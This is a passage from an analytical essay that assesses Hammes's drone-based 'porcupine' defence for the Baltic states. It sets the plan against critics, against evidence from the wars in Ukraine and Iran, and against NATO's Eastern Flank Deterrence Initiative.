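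Insurgents may tolerate a drone that often hits the wrong target, but a democratic government defending its own towns could not. Its drones would have an easier task in one respect, because, according to the article, software should identify tanks and large installations more easily than individual people. Drones can also be useful before they are reliable enough to attack, since a mistake in surveillance usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. In an insurgency, surveillance probably helps the government, whose enemies are hiding. In a Baltic invasion it should at first help the defenders, because the Russian columns would be the ones moving in the open.

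The article's most important objection concerns countermeasures. In the late nineteenth century, the Jeune École, a group of French naval thinkers, argued that small, fast and cheap torpedo boats would threaten the large warships on which British power depended. Navies responded with nets, protective bulges on hulls, quick-firing guns and destroyers, which were small and fast enough to fight the torpedo boats. Hammes prefers the precedent of the aircraft carrier, which replaced the battleship. Neither precedent shows what will happen to drones, and the article acknowledges that ballistic missiles and missile submarines outpaced the defences against them.

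Russia could try guns, electronic interference, lasers or physical barriers against Baltic drones, and smoke, camouflage or decoys against their cameras. Autonomy protects a drone only against the loss of its radio link, not against nets or bullets, and it may make decoys more effective because no operator is watching.

Hammes's plan for an annual public exercise makes this problem worse, because each display would help Russian engineers find ways to defeat the drones. For example, if the drones gave off no radio signals after launch, observers would learn not to spend money on jamming radio links. The frontline states would have to show enough to deter an invasion while keeping some of the drones' abilities secret, and Hammes does not discuss how they could do both.

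### Swarms and soldiers

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, is sceptical about autonomy itself. In *Robot Wars*, an article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, King (2024) argues that scholars who expect swarms of autonomous drones to take over the battlefield overestimate what the swarms can do, underestimate how much the drones depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that autonomous weapons will favour the attacker.

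King and Hammes both reject the idea that drones favour the attacker. Hammes goes further by arguing that defence is dominant, which does not follow from rejecting that idea. His Baltic plan partly answers King's point about other weapons because it does not rely on drones alone. His 2021 version for small states in general is more vulnerable to that criticism because it relies so heavily on long-range autonomous weapons.

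King's doubts about what swarms can do are the part of his article most likely to have dated, because he submitted it in March 2023. Whether they still hold also depends largely on what counts as a swarm. In War on the Rocks, two writers who had interviewed at least a hundred experts reported that they had seen no true swarming anywhere. They did not count a hundred drones under one operator as a swarm, because they required the machines to act as a single system and adapt together at machine speed. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes useful progress short of that standard. Better software has reduced the problem of many drones' signals colliding, and in Ukraine small drones launched from uncrewed boats have destroyed expensive air defences.

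Hammes's plan does not need a true swarm. Each drone could fly to its own area and look for a target without communicating with the rest. This would waste some drones, because ten might attack the same fuel truck while nine other trucks drove past. Cheap drones make some waste affordable, but planners would need to allow for it when deciding how many to buy.

King returned to the subject in an article that Caithness Business republished in June 2025 as *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*. By then he thought remotely piloted drones had made large manoeuvres at the Ukrainian front almost impossible, which supports Hammes's view of the defence. But he still found true autonomy rare in combat and expected it to remain so. He had similarly argued in his book *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants.

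King's strongest objection to a defence based on drones is that it still needs many soldiers. He put Ukraine's frontline combat forces at about 300,000, which would be one in twenty of the three Baltic states' total population of about six million. The Baltic states would have a shorter front to hold and might need far fewer troops. Even so, King doubted that Britain could fight a major war by enlarging its reserves while keeping its regular forces the same size, and Hammes relies on reservists even more. Drones may reduce the number of people a defence needs, but Hammes never says how many reservists his plan would require.

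### Missiles within reach of Russia's nuclear forces

Another risk is that Russia may see Hammes's long-range weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces. Fabian Hoffmann, who studies missiles at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, examined this risk in *Small State Conventional Long-Range Strike Arsenals and Strategic Stability in Europe* (July 2026), which covers the non-nuclear missiles of Finland, Norway and Sweden.

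He sorts the missions for such missiles into four sets, by whether a country uses them independently or with its other forces, and whether it wants to affect the conventional or the nuclear side of a conflict. Hammes's allied cruise missiles belong with joint operations in a conventional war. In Hammes's 2021 version, a small state might fire long-range weapons by itself. Hammes does not propose using either version against nuclear forces.

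Russia cannot rely on that intention, because a missile that can destroy an ordinary airfield may also be able to destroy one that houses nuclear bombers. Hoffmann found that the three Nordic states had bought advanced missiles but had only a limited ability to carry out the full range of missions. The overlap between those missions still created an intense perception of threat. He concluded that even small arsenals can affect strategic stability, more through what an opponent thinks their owners might intend than through what the arsenals can achieve.

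Geography adds to the problem. *Calibrating deterrence* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that NATO's northern enlargement allows its members to place weapons close to assets that Russia considers strategic. Accurate conventional missiles can also perform some tasks that once required nuclear weapons, including attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. The cruise missiles Hammes wanted could reach Moscow from Berlin with roughly 800 kilometres to spare.

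Alarm in Moscow might help deter an invasion, but it might also lead Russia to attack the launchers early in a crisis, or to treat the first missiles fired at its airfields as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Hiding the launchers among ordinary containers would give Russia less reason to attempt a first strike, because it would be less likely to destroy them all, but would also leave it with no reliable way to count them.

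Hoffmann had argued the previous September, in *Denial Won't Do* (2025), that Europe needs a punishment-based strategy for striking back at Russia with conventional weapons. He therefore accepts some of the missiles' risk for the sake of deterrence, while Hammes recommends them without weighing that risk.

Arms control could reduce the danger, but the weapons of small states would complicate negotiations. In 2021 Russia and the United States set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", as part of talks that have since stopped. SIPRI suggests that a future agreement may have to cover conventional weapons held by countries without nuclear arms. Inspectors would struggle to verify a limit on missiles that look like freight. The mines and short-range drones that the porcupine defence mainly relies on would complicate negotiations much less, because they cannot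 threaten a distant nuclear base.

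## What the wars and defence plans since 2022 show

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested many of Hammes's ideas, though in a far larger country than those he had written about. He was cautious at first. Hammes (2023) wrote in *Game-changers* that more than 90 percent of both armies' equipment dated from the twentieth century and that artillery had played a central role, with about two million rounds fired. He still thought a small number of modern weapons, together with satellites and better command systems, were shifting the advantage to the defender. By 2026 he was making much bolder claims. His slides for the National Defense University attribute 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones and describe a "no go zone" 30 to 40 kilometres deep. The slides give no sources, and other evidence supports some of their figures better than others.

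### Drones by the million

In 2019 Hammes claimed that 100 printers could make 10,000 drone bodies a day. Ukraine can now make complete drones faster than that. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, the country could make about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and a projected 7 million in 2026, or roughly 19,000 a day. Davis (2025) gave a lower figure of four million a year, still about 11,000 a day, in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the US Army War College. In his slides, Hammes mentions more than 10 million drones in Ukraine in 2026 but does not say whether that includes Russia's.

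Printing was not the main reason for this growth. Most of Ukraine's early drones were commercial products that volunteers bought and assembled, as Hammes reported in 2023, and the number of manufacturers later grew from 7 to at least 500. One long-range model on his slides has a plywood frame. Short-range drones can also cost much less than the $7,000 Polish models in the 2019 paper, and homemade ones are listed on the slides at $500 to $1,000.

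Armies use up drones quickly, however. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 RUSI estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Poland had planned to buy that many over ten years. A Baltic state would therefore need either a very large stockpile or factories that could keep working during an invasion.

### What the casualty figures count

The 96 percent figure matches a statement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, which attributes 33,988 Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones and 1,363 to artillery. The ministry counted only hits confirmed on video. Units earn points for these hits and can exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. Most drones carry a camera, so their crews can document hits more easily than artillery crews can. The statement gives no casualties from mines or rifles. The count therefore probably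 exaggerates the drones' share.

Ukraine's General Staff separately estimates all Russian losses, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the ministry's. In razomua.media's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026), the General Staff's data pointed to about 32,000 losses for March, fewer than the 35,351 that the ministry said it had on video.

The figures for September are more plausible. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, compared 32,739 casualties from drones with a General Staff total of 46,230, or about 70 percent. Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, had cited estimates of 60 to 70 percent. Both September figures come from the Ukrainian government, which has an interest in showing that its drones work. If the share was about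 70 percent, drones had replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties within three and a half years of Hammes's first assessment.

### The zone where movement is deadly

Estimates of how far the drones' control extends vary widely. A Ukrainian military spokesman put the depth of the "kill zone" at 20 kilometres in September 2026, according to Rushton. Trimble, in *Ukraine Leverages Drone Warfare As New Offensive Season Begins*, gives 10 to 15 kilometres on both sides of the front, while an article from the Hoover Institution gives 20 to 50. Part of the disagreement may come from whether people count one side of the front or both, since 15 kilometres on each side makes a zone 30 kilometres across. Hammes's figure is towards the high end but not absurd.

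Inside the zone, Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults. Michael Kofman, the analyst who had questioned the RAND wargames, visited the front in early 2026 and found that Russian attempts to infiltrate the Ukrainian lines had failed to produce meaningful gains (Kofman and Evans, *Update from the Battlefield*, 2026). This is close to the defence dominance that Hammes predicted if both sides had many drones.

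A zone 20 kilometres deep would cover only a tenth of the road from the Russian border to Tallinn, but it would include the border city of Narva. Russian drones could reach just as far into Estonia, where reservists would be trying to lay mines and move containers into place. Weather could also weaken the defence. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 Russian soldiers on 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked in fog, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). A single day is weak evidence, but an invader can choose to attack in bad weather.

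A more serious problem for Hammes is that Russia kept attacking despite its losses. Rushton's *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (2026) reports a record daily loss of 2,980 on 8 November, based on Ukrainian figures. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) puts the month's total at 68,104 killed and wounded, also citing Ukraine's General Staff. A Ukrainian corps blamed part of the toll on Russian commanders who had to take places by a fixed date and could not call off failed attacks. Moscow has accepted enormous losses for small gains, which is not how Hammes's rational aggressor would behave. Deterring it may require heavier losses than a Baltic state could inflict.

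### Autonomy and jamming

Hammes was right about the danger of jamming. In 2023 he cited RUSI researchers who credited Russian jamming with most of Ukraine's drone losses.

Autonomy has spread much more slowly than cheap drones. Hammes's slides list more than 100,000 autonomous attack drones delivered in 2025, which would be about 2.5 percent of Davis's estimate of four million drones a year. Davis adds that most drones still rely on a computer on the ground for AI processing, and so need a link to it, because their batteries could not power the processing for long. One of the newer Ukrainian models on the slides can attack fixed targets autonomously but needs a remote pilot to attack moving ones, such as the fuel trucks in Hammes's Baltic plan.

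Ukraine has fought effectively with mostly piloted drones. Some now trail a fibre-optic cable, which protects the pilot's link from jamming without any autonomy. Hammes did not foresee this in 2019. It makes his plan easier to carry out, because a reservist can choose the target, but it also requires many trained pilots, which he had hoped to avoid.

Hammes also warned in 2019 that planners should not count on an easy technological fix for drone swarms, and that missiles were much too expensive to use against them. Part of Ukraine's solution has been to shoot down drones with cheap drones. Hammes's slides list 33,000 kills in March 2026 beside a single interceptor model that costs $2,500. The number probably comes from the Ministry of Defence, which reported 33,686 interceptions that month but did not credit them all to one model. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*,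 concluded that such rapid progress in countermeasures raises doubts about whether drones will stay dominant.

### Evolution or revolution?

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks people exaggerate how much new weapons have changed the war in Ukraine. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) named Hammes among those who saw a military revolution there. Biddle judges weapons by their results. Russia lost between 50 and 96 percent of its initial tanks in the first 350 days of the war. Germany's tank losses in 1943, including replacements, were 113 percent of the number it had at the start of that year, but few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

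Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. With drones finding targets, Ukrainian guns caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as continuing a long trend. Armies adapt to deadlier weapons by spreading out, digging in and hiding, so the weapons kill far fewer people than tests would suggest. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), a shorter version of his argument, calls the net result "closer to evolution than revolution".

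Biddle also denied that the defence had become dominant. Russia seized about 109,000 square kilometres in the first month of the invasion, roughly the combined area of Estonia and Latvia. Ukraine retook about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv that September, despite Russia's drones and precision weapons. In his view, skilled attackers could still break through defences that were shallow, badly prepared or short of reserves. Attacks on deep, well-prepared defences usually failed, as they had in both world wars.

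Later fighting has weakened his argument about weapons. His artillery calculation assumed that shells caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, but drones now cause most of them. Russia has largely stopped sending tanks into assaults, though armies in 1943 kept doing so despite heavier losses. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine together meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs.

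But both armies have adapted, as Biddle expected. Small groups of soldiers now hold the front, and Ukrainian forces have hung netting over supply routes. Ukraine has lost its lead in drones, according to Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, which reproduces Kofman's interview. Davis doubts that either side of the debate is asking the right question. An army must gather troops to hold a position as well as to take one, and drones make this dangerous in both cases.

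Biddle's point about preparation matters most for the Baltic states. The stalemate of 2025 and 2026 does not refute it, because both armies had had years to prepare. The opening weeks of 2022, when Russia took a lot of land, are a better guide to the sudden war Hammes feared.

### A deterrent that Russia never faced

Ukraine could lose an area the size of two Baltic states and keep fighting. It then had four years and a great deal of foreign aid to build its drone force. In 2022 it could make only about 5,000 drones a year, so Moscow had no large drone defence to fear when it decided to invade. The war is strong evidence of what cheap drones can do to an invading army, but it offers almost no evidence about whether a large drone force would have prevented the invasion.

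Some of Hammes's other ideas worked from the start. In the opening days of the invasion, Ukrainian special forces and local reservists on off-road vehicles hit Russian supply units far behind the leading troops. They used portable anti-tank weapons rather than drones, but the attacks support his belief that local knowledge would help part-time soldiers. Hammes also reported in a 2023 paper that, by early March 2022, five companies were sharing satellite images that helped Ukraine track Russian forces. Maxar, a satellite company, helped fund the paper.

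Continued peace in the Baltic states would not settle whether drones deter Russia either. Mamedov (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the threat of a conventional Russian invasion there remains limited. If he is right, Russia might stay away whether or not its neighbours buy drones.

### Azerbaijan, Russia and Iran

Cheap weapons can also help an attacker, as they helped Azerbaijan against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Hammes's 2023 paper cites a count of 743 pieces of Armenian equipment destroyed, 563 of them (about three-quarters) certainly by drones. Even if the age of the Armenian weapons explains the defeat, as Hammes has argued, a Baltic army without good protection against drones could be defeated in the same way, however well it used its own drones.

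Russia has shown that it can use drones to punish a country without advancing. Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026) reports that Russia aims to produce up to 1,000 long-range Geran-2 drones a day. Gwara Media's *Russia lost over 35,000 soldiers in March* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that it intercepted 89.9 percent of Russian missiles and drones in March 2026. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 drones would get through. Kofman thinks Ukraine's real vulnerability is the skies above its cities. Roadside mines and short-range drones would not protect Riga from such attacks.

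Long-range weapons would at least let a small state hit back. In his slides, Hammes credits Ukrainian missiles with halving Russia's oil exports, again without a source. Yet according to the account of Kofman's interview, Russian oil revenues were surging because of the 2026 war with Iran. Both could be true if higher prices made up for lost sales, but then the attacks would have put less pressure on Moscow than Hammes implies.

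That war is the closest thing to a test of whether cheap weapons deter a stronger enemy. Iran had thousands of attack drones and a large stock of inexpensive ballistic missiles, and the United States and Israel attacked it anyway. Other things shaped that decision, so one case cannot show that cheap weapons never deter. Once the war began, the weapons did heavy damage. Defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but the attacks still destroyed American radar systems and used up scarce interceptors, and one drone killed six American service members.

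Iran fired drones and missiles at the small Gulf states. By 2 March, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles aimed at it. Horowitz and Kahn put the price of an Iranian attack drone at about $35,000 and of an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so all 689 drones cost roughly as much as six interceptors. The Emirates are much richer than Latvia, but Horowitz and Kahn still warned that Gulf states might run short of air defences within a week. The United States had copied the Iranian drone and used its own version in the first wave of attacks. Cheap weapons gave Iran a way to hurt the United States, but they also helped larger powers attack smaller ones.

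### NATO's new defences

NATO has since adopted a concept, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, that resembles Hammes's in several ways. It began after General Christopher Donahue took command of the US Army in Europe and Africa in December 2024 and concluded that the allies had largely lost their ability to deter Russia on land. His planners ran a wargame in April 2025 and soon afterwards added a deep defence using uncrewed systems. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work, described it in Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026).

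The initiative relies on deterrence by denial. Like Hammes, Rosenberg expects Russia to try to seize territory quickly and then use nuclear threats to keep it. Defenders would use a largely uncrewed zone along the border to find Russian forces, disrupt them with cheap drones, and destroy those that remained with artillery, missiles and longer-range drones. Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German, Dutch and other allied units would run most of the zone.

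Rosenberg names Air-Land Battle, an American concept from the Cold War, as the inspiration and does not mention Hammes, so the resemblance is not evidence that the 2019 paper influenced NATO. Hammes gave the main role to local reservists, whereas the initiative supports NATO's existing plans and regular brigades. He accepted that some drones would fly without any link, but the planners' top priority is a data network that would let one country detect a target and another attack it. The planners also want drones to wear down an invader until NATO's soldiers can manoeuvre, which the soldiers could not do if the defence were as dominant as Hammes believes.

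Much of this does not exist yet. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance stresses that the initiative is "not a plan" and says the allies have to develop and field 50 capabilities. Rosenberg told Manea that the main obstacle was industrial, because the allies could not yet build enough weapons at a low enough price or replace them fast enough. Resistance to jamming also needs more work. NATO still depends heavily on the United States for transport, satellites, intelligence and long-range weapons, a weakness Hammes had wanted to reduce. Rosenberg thinks Russia could threaten the eastern flank in strength within about two years of the end of fighting in Ukraine.

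The frontline states have made more visible progress. Poland is building bunkers and deploying anti-drone systems under its East Shield programme. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are preparing likely invasion routes in peacetime, much as Hammes advised, by installing obstacles and sensors along a joint Baltic Defence Line. Poland, Romania and other countries on the eastern flank have received several American-made interceptor drone systems, and the US Army sent the same type to the Middle East within days of the start of the Iran war.

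In 2025 the three Baltic states, Poland and Finland also gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, and the other two early in 2026. The ban covers mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near. Hammes preferred mines that a reservist on watch would set off, so the core of his plan did not require any country to leave the treaty.
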